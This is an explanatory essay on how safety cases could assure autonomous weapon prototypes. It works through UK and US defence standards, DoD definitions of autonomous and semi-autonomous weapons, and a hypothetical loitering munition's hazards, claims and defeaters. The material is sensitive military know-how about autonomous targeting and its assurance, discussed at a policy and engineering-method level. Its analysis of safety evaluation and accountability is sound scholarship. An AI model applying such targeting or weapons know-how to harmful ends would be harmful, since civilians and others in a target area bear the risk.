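# Safety cases for autonomous weapon prototypes and the pressure to field them early

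## Safety cases, autonomous weapons and the meaning of fielding

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, and so do suppliers of military equipment in the United Kingdom. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can choose targets and attack them by itself after a person has switched it on. A safety case for such a weapon would have to give good reasons to believe that the weapon will seldom use force against people or objects its commanders did not mean to attack. Gathering the evidence takes time, and a government at war, or afraid of falling behind a rival, has a motive to put a prototype into service before the work is complete.

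### Claim, argument and evidence

Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) divides a safety case into three parts. The claim is that a system has some property, for instance that a braking system is safe. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. "Assurance case" is the broader term for cases of this form, which may also concern security, reliability or other properties.

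*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes construction as the latest British industry to adopt safety cases, which it uses for high-rise housing. The change followed the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Suppose the owner of a block of flats claims that a fire in one flat will not endanger the people in the others, and offers as evidence a laboratory report that a certain model of front door resists fire for thirty minutes. The report gives little support by itself, so the argument has to add that the doors in the building match the tested model, that they swing shut unaided, and that firefighters normally arrive within half an hour. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence, so a full case branches downwards like a tree. An inspector who notices that residents wedge their doors open has found a defeater, which is a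 specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Rushby calls arguments of this kind inductive, because true premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. Britain's nuclear industry began writing them after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and let industry choose how to meet them. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led the European Community to require "safety reports" from hazardous plants. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended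 safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Rushby records that reportable offshore accidents in British waters fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed after the disaster. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that critics find no robust evidence that it works as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt it mainly because it looks sensible. They also warn that it can become a paperwork exercise.

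Early safety cases were prose narratives, and their limits became clear when they had to cover software. In the late 1970s, British engineers were preparing a case for an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown relied on computers, and they had no good way to account for the computers in the narrative. According to Rushby, they solved this by requiring an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Autonomous weapons pose a harder version of the same problem because their software picks the target.

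British defence procurement took up the idea in stages. An interim version of Defence Standard 00-56 appeared in April 1991, and the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996) replaced it. According to Menon, Hawkins and colleagues in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Issue 4, from 2007, obliged contractors to produce a structured argument with diverse evidence. Issue 8 is the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). In its guidance on the standard, the ministry asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument about one particular use of the system in one particular setting. Every safety case therefore applies only to stated operating conditions, which for a weapon are the places, weather, targets, enemy measures and modes of use. The ministry also requires the remaining risks to be both tolerable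 and as low as reasonably practicable, so a supplier who could cheaply reduce a tolerable risk further still has to do so.

### The American habit: hazard analysis and a standard

The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the standard safety procedure for the whole US Department of Defense. The current text is Change 1, of 27 September 2023. Engineers list a system's hazards, rate each by severity and probability, eliminate those they can and reduce the others. Officials of a suitable rank then accept whatever risk remains. If a contract invokes the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory for the contractor, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for procurement staff.

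Software goes through an extra step, described in a briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association. Engineers grade how much control the software has over a hazard, with "Autonomous" as the top grade. That grade and the severity of the hazard determine the "level of rigor", a list of analysis and testing tasks. The team uses the results of these tasks to reassess the risk. If it doesn't complete them, the hazard is assigned a risk level because of the unfinished work.

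Both traditions produce hazard lists and test results, but they differ in whether they state the argument for safety. Rushby observes that standards generally specify the evidence but not why it should be enough. His main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, which list 71 objectives without explaining why meeting them makes software safe. An engineer who wants to use a newer method therefore has to justify it against unstated reasoning.

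The standards' record is strong evidence in their favor. Rushby, writing in 2015, knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. Decades of use on similar aircraft provide some of the assurance that would otherwise have to come from an explicit argument. A new kind of weapon has no such history, so the missing argument matters more. Rushby also worries that a custom-written safety case may have few readers apart from its developers and the regulator, and that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. He would rather see developers build their cases from templates that many specialists have already scrutinized.

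According to another NDIA briefing, from 2024, a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, and a successor, 882F, was planned, subject to approval. American policy on autonomous weapons relies on 882E for system safety and does not require a safety case by name. For an American weapon, the safety case is therefore a benchmark for judging the official evidence, and a programme office need not have written one.

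### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

Most people in this debate use the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. No new text appears to be public, so the wording here is from the January 2023 version.

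The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. The Israeli Harpy, a drone, arguably qualifies. It has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. The person who launches it chooses the area and the time, and the drone uses its sensors to select which radar to hit.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile is the usual example: the pilot picks an aircraft, and the missile steers itself to it. Some missiles lock on only after launch, and their classification depends partly on how crews use them. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches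 on.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without further input but allow an operator to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. An example is a ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to a popular shorthand, in which a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. It adds that the American definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is, and that countries have not agreed on a common definition.

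The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is hard to apply in practice, starting with the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not every tank of a given model. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the operator has supplied little more than a description for the software to match vehicles against. The department's directive does not settle whether this is still semi-autonomous use.

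A second difficulty is that the two definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets alone, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only what an operator has chosen. A weapon that can select targets alone but isn't meant to do so fits both. Tan's example is the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage. On that account, the Altius is autonomous by capability and semi-autonomous in practice. Tan reasonably reads the definition as covering weapons that are both able and authorised to act alone, although the text doesn't include the word "authorised".

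The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, shows how little outsiders can learn from watching a weapon work. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Without a link, nobody could call the drone back, but that does not show who had chosen the target, since a fire-and-forget missile also flies without a link.

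American policy requires top Pentagon officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review for urgent military need. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous also matters for a safety case. If a human makes a decision in every Altius attack, evidence that operators reliably choose the right targets supports a claim about the weapon, but that evidence no longer applies once a commander or a software update removes the human decision.

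### Prototypes, formal development and fielding

A prototype is a version built to try out a design before its development and testing are complete. Engineers may build and fly several prototypes before formal development begins. For the largest American programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", a set decision point in the procurement system. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase.

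The Department of Defense defines fielding as placing a weapon into operational use, or making it available for such use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. The definition applies regardless of how the weapon was procured, and it explicitly includes prototyping efforts. A prototype that goes to a unit for use against an enemy has been fielded, even if its makers still call it a demonstrator and plan more trials.

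Without that rule, a service could avoid the checks that come before fielding by never declaring the weapon finished. The rule also applies those checks when the risk rises. On a test range, engineers choose the targets, clear the area and stand by to end the flight, so a safety case for trials can rely on those precautions. In operational use, the precautions are gone, and civilians and a hostile army are present. The boundary is still open to argument when a unit deployed abroad runs an "experiment" with a live weapon. The directive's test is whether the weapon is available for operational use, and a commander under attack may judge that differently from the office that shipped it.

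### Failure, unintended engagement and acceptable risk

A safety case for a weapon has to address both unintended engagements and failures. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. Failure is a broader term, which the Department of Defense applies to any loss of intended function, real or perceived. The causes it lists include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. A weapon's safety case has to assume that somebody is trying to make the system fail, which a chemical plant's mostly does not. Many failures are harmless to bystanders, as when a missile loses its target and falls into the sea, but some end in an unintended engagement.

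The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Some such qualification is unavoidable, because a weapon that never fired would cause no unintended engagements but would be useless. However, the definition makes the weapon's military value part of what counts as acceptable risk, and the directive attaches no number to "acceptable". Under the directive, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The British test is stricter on paper, because it includes a duty to keep reducing tolerable risks where practicable.

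Safety therefore has to be kept distinct from effectiveness and legality. Effectiveness is how well the weapon does its job, so a drone that aborts nine attacks in ten may be very safe but ineffective. For legality, American policy also requires a separate review of whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. A commander who deliberately directs an accurate weapon at civilians commits a crime, even though the engagement is not unintended. If a drone strikes a friendly truck by mistake, the engagement is unintended but may be legal. Safety and legality still overlap, because the directive's standard for unacceptable collateral damage refers to the law of war.

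Most safety evidence comes from verification, validation and testing. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the intended use. Software specified to recognise a certain tank at two kilometres in daylight could pass every verification test and still fail validation if the enemy covers its tanks with netting. Developmental tests help engineers find and correct faults while they build the system. In operational tests, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions, which for autonomous weapons should include an opponent who adapts. The Department of Defense requires both kinds of test whatever the procurement route, including fast prototyping. It also requires new tests when the software changes after initial operational testing, to confirm that critical safety features still work.

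## What the safety case would have to show

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a company has built a prototype that searches for armoured vehicles. Before launch, an operator draws a five-by-five-kilometre box on a map and sets a thirty-minute limit. Inside the box, recognition software scores every vehicle the cameras pick up. If the score is high, the munition attacks without further approval. If the score is middling, the munition sends the operator a picture and keeps circling until it gets an answer. The operator can also call off an attack if the radio link works and there is time. Under the American definitions, this is an autonomous weapon, but it counts as operator-supervised only while someone can actually stop it.

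The top claim has to include the operating conditions. For this prototype, it might be that the munition is acceptably safe when trained operators use it with a named software version, in daylight, over open farmland with at least three kilometres' visibility, against three listed types of enemy vehicle, and despite listed kinds of jamming, camouflage and decoy. Eight smaller claims support it: the developers have identified the hazards; the software separates targets from non-targets; engagements stay inside the set area and time limit; the munition aborts or prompts the operator when a score is doubtful; operators understand the munition and can stop it; it withstands jamming, decoys and intrusion; updates do not invalidate earlier evidence; and somebody monitors the weapon once it is in service.

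### Setting the conditions

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), describes an eight-stage method for building such an argument. Most of its examples are civilian, such as office robots, cars and insulin pumps. Each stage produces documents that serve as evidence, and ends with a reusable outline of claims that developers fill in for their own system. Developers repeat the stages because a late design decision can reveal a hazard that nobody saw at the start.

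In the first stage, developers define the operating context by writing down what the system does autonomously, the domain it will work in and the scenarios it may meet there. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, Hawkins and colleagues want "children" and "adults" listed separately because the differences between them affect safety. The munition's developers would face the same choice with "vehicle". A combine harvester, a recovery vehicle and a burnt-out tank with people sheltering behind it pose different problems, but every added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open setting. Some will go unexamined, and the developers have to argue, from expert review and field data, that these are few.

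The York method then divides the top claim in two: the system is safe inside its stated conditions, and it stays safe if it ends up outside them. The munition's case must support both claims, because fog can form in twenty minutes and refugees can enter a box that was empty at launch.

### Hazards and the rules that follow from them

Finding the hazards is the work of the second stage. Analysts break each scenario into steps, find the points at which the system has to choose, and compare what is really there with what the software has registered. For each combination, they write down where every available choice would lead. Part of the munition's analysis might look like this:

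| In view | Software's result | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank in an empty field | Tank | Attack | Intended engagement |
| Enemy tank in an empty field | No vehicle | Keep searching | Missed target |
| Tractor | Tank | Attack | Unintended engagement |
| Tractor | Doubtful | Ask the operator | Depends on the operator |
| Enemy tank beside an ambulance | Tank | Attack | Probably unacceptable collateral damage |

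In the ambulance example, the software recognises the tank correctly, but the attack is still wrong. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which an insulin pump detects a rise in blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged. They therefore define a hazardous scenario without the software's reading, which they treat as a possible cause. The hazard here is that a searching munition attacks while an ambulance stands beside a tank. A developer who measured only recognition accuracy would miss this hazard.

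The evidence for this claim would be the full analysis, a review by qualified people outside the team, and simulations to find combinations the analysts overlooked. A defeater would be finding that the analysts compiled their list of vehicles in winter, when no harvesters were in the fields.

In the third stage, developers turn the hazards into rules for the whole system, which the guidance calls the safe operating concept. One rule might be that the munition must not attack without approval while anyone on foot is visible within 100 metres of the target. Soldiers often walk beside tanks, so this rule would stop the munition from attacking many lawful targets without approval. The concept can also restrict the domain or the system's autonomy after a fault. If a camera fails, for example, the munition might keep searching but attack only with approval.

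In the fourth stage, engineers divide these rules among the components. At each level, they have to show that the detailed requirements keep the intent of the broader ones, which is difficult for software that learns from examples. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in templates for safety arguments, written at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). They treat the training data as the main statement of what such software has to do. Engineers can trace a rule about ambulances to a set of labelled pictures and to test cases, but usually not to the part of a neural network that carries it out. Correct results for the tested ambulances therefore do not establish that the software will handle other ambulances correctly. The templates require a set of requirements to be well defined, complete and valid. A set can meet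 one of these criteria and fail another; for example, a clear list of rules might leave out ambulances.

### Telling targets from non-targets

The recognition claim needs test results from the stated conditions, broken down by vehicle type, distance, viewing angle and weather, because an overall accuracy figure could hide poor results on one type of vehicle. It also needs flight trials against real vehicles, and a very low claimed error rate can require a very large number of them. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the pictures must be correctly labelled and representative, though rare and dangerous cases may need a larger share of the data than their real frequency. One defeater would be that the developers took the training and test pictures on the same few flights, since a good score might then partly reflect training on the same fields.

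In the York method's fifth stage, developers justify their main design decisions, and in the sixth they look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces. Duplicate sensors are a common safeguard, but identical sensors share the same weaknesses, so low sun would dazzle two matching cameras at once. A thermal sensor beside an ordinary camera gives better protection because the two tend to fail in different conditions.

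To search for failures, analysts apply a list of prompt words to each component. For "Part of", they might ask what happens when only a turret shows above a hedge. Hawkins and colleagues suggest extra prompts for autonomous systems, including "Erroneous but Credible". For the munition, this would be a confident and plausible report of a tank where there is only a tractor.

### Staying in the box and knowing when to stop

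The claim that engagements stay inside the box and within the time limit is precise enough to prove mathematically. Engineers could model the control software and prove that it never issues an attack command after thirty minutes or from outside the box. The York method's eighth stage, verification, covers such proofs alongside testing and simulation. A test can use the real weapon but covers only a sample of situations. Simulation can easily cover rare or dangerous situations, if its model of the world is good enough. A proof covers every case in the model, but it holds for the real weapon only if the model is accurate. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise developers to combine proof with testing.

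A false position would undermine this claim. If an enemy broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals, the munition can apply a correct rule while two kilometres from where it should be. The case would need trials with counterfeit signals, and the munition would probably need a second means of navigation.

The seventh stage, on operation outside the stated conditions, covers safety margins. In one example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour uses a limit of 12. The munition could likewise treat its box as 300 metres smaller on every side, which would also help with tanks that drive across the boundary during the dive. Some conditions are harder to measure than distance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and has no clear way to detect when sleet has become snow. The munition's visibility limit has the same weakness if the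 munition carries no instrument that measures visibility.

To show that the munition aborts or queries the operator when a score is doubtful, developers need evidence that errors are more frequent when scores are low, including for objects absent from the training data. A high score for something unfamiliar, such as a new model of crop sprayer, would defeat this claim because the munition would not query the operator. An independent monitor that checks each attack decision against fixed limits could catch some of these errors.

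The designers also need a plan for how an aborted flight will end. The guidance calls this a minimum risk strategy, and the right one depends on the machine. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise to a safer depth, but a car in a storm can't make the weather safer. The munition might fly to a chosen field, disarm itself and land, but the designers would have to justify the risk of leaving explosive where somebody could find it.

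Evidence that operators understand the munition and can stop it has to come from trials with typical soldiers under realistic pressure, with more than one munition in the air. A trial that used the company's own engineers would leave the claim in doubt, because they know the system far better than a soldier would. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver who takes over from an autonomous car can need around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering. If the munition's dive lasts 15 seconds, a stop button may offer little protection against a mistaken attack. Operators may also lose skill because they rarely intervene, or cancel a correct action because they misunderstand it.

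### Enemy action, updates and monitoring

A separate team has to test the claim that the munition withstands jamming, decoys and intrusion by trying to defeat the munition. The team would jam the radio link, put out inflatable tanks, look for ways into the software, and paint patterns on lorries so that the software classifies them as armour. If the team used only decoys that the developers had prepared for, that would be a defeater for the claim.

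*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tests should not be left to offices that work separately. Security testers may look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks the mechanics, and both may approve the system without examining whether doctored sensor data can cause a dangerous action.

The framework was written mostly by people who work in the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Its top-level claim is that a system will do the job it was built for and create no unacceptable risks, from development to disposal, as long as people use it only for its stated purposes and under its stated conditions. Because this claim combines effectiveness and safety, impressive military results could make a reviewer more lenient about risk. A weapon's developers would do better to argue the two separately.

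The framework has three phases. Developers first prepare by describing the system and its mission, defining the claims, and agreeing on what evidence the case needs and how people will review it. They then establish assurance through repeated assessment and improvement, until the people responsible accept the top claim. After fielding the system, they have to maintain that assurance. Kapusta and colleagues set no thresholds for performance or risk and prescribe no test methods. They expect clearer requirements to speed up fielding, but they report no programme in which this has happened.

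In the maintenance phase, the case must show that updates do not undo earlier evidence. Suppose the developers retrain the software to recognise a fourth type of vehicle. The change may alter its scores for tractors, so results from the old version no longer show how the new one behaves. The case needs repeat tests, a record of the version on each munition, and a list of the claims that depend on the recognition software. If a unit in the field had munitions with different versions, that would be a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues put this concern near the top of their argument, where they separate the claim that a system meets its requirements at deployment from the claim that it will continue to meet them.

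Monitoring requires working recorders, a routine for collecting reports from units, and an office with the authority to suspend the weapon. Kapusta and colleagues want developers to track performance, changes in the surroundings and mishaps, and to reassess the system regularly and after major changes. This is unusually hard for a weapon that can be used only once, because each attack destroys the camera and jamming may already have cut the link. The engagements most likely to go wrong may therefore leave the fewest records, and testing before fielding cannot remove that defeater.

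### Joining the claims together

The Adelard templates allow five types of step for connecting these pieces: developers may split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim, make it more precise, calculate or prove it, or support it directly with evidence. Each step also needs a side claim that explains why it is valid. For the step that divides the munition's top claim into eight, the side claim is that the eight together are enough. All eight concern a single munition, so the step fails if a unit launches ten munitions over the same box and nobody has studied how they interact. The York method has the same limit, because it covers individual systems and leaves out the extra problems of systems that work together.

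Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish defeaters that give reason to think a claim is false from those that only weaken the support for it. A trial in which the munition dived at a harvester is an example of the first kind, and an overlap between training and test flights is an example of the second. Developers can respond with new evidence or by narrowing the claim, though this often only partly resolves the defeater.

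Where developers can find no practicable safeguard for the learned software, the suggested options include not deploying the system and deploying it "in limited capacity to gain confidence". Limited deployment is a modest step for a surveillance drone, but for the munition it would mean live attacks based on a safety case with a known gap. The templates were not meant to settle whether that is acceptable, since they were written with an unarmed transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind and expressly exclude autonomous war-fighting systems.

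### When the weapon takes over the soldier's judgement

British military practice certifies equipment and people separately. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a handgun. Certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance show that the gun is "safe to operate", while training and qualification show that a soldier can "operate safely", which includes judging when to pull the trigger. Together they form the safety case. The paper represents the two as circles that move closer as autonomy increases. When software inside the weapon controls the decision to fire, the circles overlap, because a judgement that a trained person used to make is now built into the equipment.

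Existing authorities are poorly equipped for this overlap. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains that equipment authorities cannot assess unpredictable learned software with their usual methods, while training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate data. In the munition's case, neither could tell whether a set of pictures had produced sound decisions about tractors. *Safe to operate itself safely*, a Cranfield University web page about the doctoral project behind both papers, states that no policy exists in this area.

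The project proposes a further certificate to confirm that a weapon is "safe to operate itself safely" while in an autonomous state. It would supplement the existing certificates, since the munition still has a motor and a fuze, and people still have to launch it. Assessors would examine the system in layers, from individual computations and software architecture to the complete platform, its data, its surroundings and its effects on local communities. The work would begin with preparing the organisation before purchase and continue through disposal. During this process, officials would decide whether the project should continue and whether the system needs autonomy at all, given the cost.

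Spayne and colleagues suspect it often does not. Most of the twenty people they interviewed from the ministry and industry confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The researchers recommend treating autonomy as a setting that operators can turn up or down. For example, the munition might attack by itself over empty farmland but need approval for every attack near a village.

A new system would first receive interim accreditation. Full accreditation would follow extensive operational use with consistent records, and officials could withdraw it at any time. This approach would suit an unarmed survey vessel better than a munition, which would have to be used in live attacks to gain full accreditation. Some of those attacks would leave no record, and a software update could raise doubts about whether much of the earlier experience still applied. Spayne and colleagues accept that full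 assurance is unattainable because nobody can know how such a system will respond to every new situation. They have identified a real gap in British certification, but there is little evidence yet that their certificate can fill it. According to Cranfield University, the framework was still being tested in workshops.

### What "acceptably safe" means for a weapon

None of these methods specifies how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues take a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, and Kapusta and colleagues leave the criteria to each programme. Bloomfield and colleagues define "acceptably safe" largely by official approval. The responsible officials must agree that the system meets its safety requirements well enough to sign it off, normally under Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule.

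It also matters whose safety is at stake. Spayne and colleagues imagine a ship whose software seals a burning compartment with engineers inside to keep the fire from reaching leaking fuel. This makes the ship safer but kills the engineers. British safety law starts with employees. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* cites the employer's duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and as a matter of policy requires risk to be reduced in all defence activities. *JSP 815 Element 5 Supervision contracting and control activities* notes that statutory duties usually apply only within the UK. The common-law duty of care applies to service personnel and to others who "may be affected by such activities", wherever they are. The examples of "others" are cadets, contractors and visiting personnel. A farmer in the munition's search box is also affected,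 but the guidance was probably not written with civilians like this in mind.

The munition's safety case should therefore name the people it is meant to protect: the launch crew, friendly troops, civilians, and enemy soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It does not cover enemy crews who are still fighting, because they are the intended targets. Protecting one group can endanger another. For example, a longer launch range keeps the crew away from enemy fire but makes it harder for them to know who has entered the target area. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who bear a risk often differ from those who accept it, as when car engineers decide on behalf of other road users. A farmer in the target area is even further removed from the decision than those road users are.

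The safety case would also need a standard of comparison. Hawkins and colleagues recall that Britain's Law Commission asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. The munition could be compared with an artillery barrage on the same fields, with a drone that a pilot steers to its target, or with no attack at all. It might seem safe compared with the barrage but dangerous compared with the piloted drone. An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. If most of the munition's errors involve harvesters, farm workers bear nearly all the danger. This is a reason to set limits for particular scenarios as well as an overall limit.

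The officials who accept the risk can take military need into account. Spayne and colleagues explain that "duty holders" in the Royal Navy can authorise departures from safety rules for military gain, and that more senior ones may accept greater risks to life. A commanding officer may also breach the rules immediately and without permission if the breach is justifiable, and is accountable for it. Ministry of Defence (2026) guidance still uses the title of Executive Duty Holder, though only for specific activities.

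Military need also affects what counts as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed vehicles with only passive defences, for which they saw limited tension between operations and safety. For the munition, almost every additional safeguard, whether a smaller box, a wider margin or a higher score before an attack, reduces the number of targets it can destroy. Whether a safeguard is practicable then depends on how badly the army needs those tanks destroyed, which will differ between peacetime and an invasion. A sound case would state this trade-off openly and name the official who made it. Otherwise, officials under pressure can loosen the threshold until the existing evidence meets it.

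### Weapons aimed at people

The munition searches for machines built for combat. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One of the strongest arguments for the ban is that nobody could complete a safety case for such weapons.

Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their role and conduct, which a camera often cannot show. A fighter who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected, and a farmer may carry a rifle to guard livestock. Engineers could verify recognition software against a written description of a fighter, but they could not validate the description, because a lawful target and a protected person can look the same. Enemy fighters who learn which features the software detects can also change clothes to avoid being recognized.

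Proportionality is also hard to test. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that advantage depends on the commander's plans and the state of the battle. The same strike might be lawful one day and unlawful the next, so testers have no fixed set of right answers.

Bell (2025), in a paper for a US Army War College fellowship, finds that similar problems with human control, discrimination, proportionality and accountability recur in older methods of war: unrestricted submarine warfare, anti-personnel mines and "signature" drone strikes, in which operators attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, often without knowing their identities. Signature strikes are the closest comparison, because they show that the difficulty exists even when people do the matching. The analogy counts against the hope that better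 pattern recognition alone will solve the problem, though it can't prove that software will always do badly.

A safety case is easier to make if the weapon operates where it seldom has to judge whether a person may be attacked. Suppose it guards a fenced military strip that civilians cannot easily enter. The claim that no civilians are present then depends on fences, warnings and patrols, which engineers can collect evidence about. This is a good reason to think that some safety cases could succeed. However, soldiers may surrender or be wounded anywhere, and a civilian may get through the fence. The operating conditions also have to hold throughout the war, and a commander short of troops may move the weapon to a town, where its safety case no longer applies.

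Another reply is that humans make mistakes too. Tired and frightened soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people, and armies do not demand proof that they never will. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in *Ethik und Militär*, accepts that unreliability should affect how, when and where armies use these weapons, but denies that it justifies a blanket conclusion about them. The article also rejects comparing machines directly with humans, and instead compares people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. That comparison is right for the munition too, because a careless operator could draw its box around a village.

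This comparison is difficult for weapons aimed at people because it would need reliable records of how often soldiers in similar situations attack the wrong person, including mistakes that nobody noticed. Weapons with the same software can also all repeat the same mistake until somebody discovers it, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. A lower average error rate would be an advantage, but it would not rule out a long run of identical mistakes.

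The objection is therefore strongest for weapons used among civilians, where the recognition claim has no specification that anyone could validate. It has less force for a weapon in a closed military zone, and even less for the munition, because tanks have shapes that a camera can record. The munition's developers would still need evidence of what it does if a tank's crew is climbing out with their hands up.

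## How the case is assessed and officially reviewed

An independent assessor should look for flaws in the munition's safety case before anyone relies on it. The assessor can start at the top claim and work down to the test reports and analyses, checking at each branch that the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. The assessor then works back up from the evidence, which may reveal that a report concerns an older version of the software, that a June trial is the only support for a claim about the whole year, or that some documents support no claim at all.

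Suppose the case cites forty flights over farmland in which the munition never attacked a tractor. The assessor would want the flight logs as well as the summary, and a list of any flights the developers left out. If the cameras saw only six tractors in forty flights, the claim rests on six encounters. The assessor would also ask who chose the fields, and whether those tractors resembled the ones in the training pictures. Each question is meant to find a defeater, a reason to doubt the claim. The hardest defeaters to find involve things missing from the file, such as harvesters or a second munition over the same area.

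### Judging confidence

In his 2015 paper, Rushby assesses the links between claims by logic and the links from evidence to claims by weight. A test result carries weight if it would be unlikely were the claim false. Suppose, using invented figures, that munitions with good recognition software pass a tractor trial 95 per cent of the time, and those with poor software pass it 80 per cent of the time. An assessor who was 50 per cent confident in the software before the trial should be only about 54 per cent confident after a pass. A harder trial, with half-hidden harvesters in low sun, might pass 90 per cent of munitions with good software and 10 per cent of those with poor software. A pass would then justify 90 per cent confidence.

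Small doubts also accumulate. If the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the munition's eight supporting claims, and the claims are independent, the confidence that all eight are true is about 66 per cent. If the claims are not independent, it could be as low as 60 per cent. Real assessors rarely have figures this exact, and a precise number may really be a guess. The arithmetic still shows why it is risky to approve a long argument because each step looks fairly good.

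### Leveson's objection and Assurance 2.0

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful results in its favour. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. Rushby shares the worry. The people who wrote the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, for example, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assessor can't fully correct this bias afterwards, because the people who wrote the case have already chosen the tests.

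Robin Bloomfield and Rushby responded with Assurance 2.0, a method they set out in a 2020 manifesto and developed in later papers. It makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Authors record each serious doubt, investigate it, and leave the doubt and the answer in the file, where a reviewer can judge whether the answer is good enough. They also have to ask how likely their evidence would be if the claim were false, as in the tractor example. Where possible, the smaller claims should logically guarantee the larger one, so that the remaining uncertainty lies in the evidence and in openly stated assumptions. Authors list any doubts they can't remove, and somebody has to accept them as risks.

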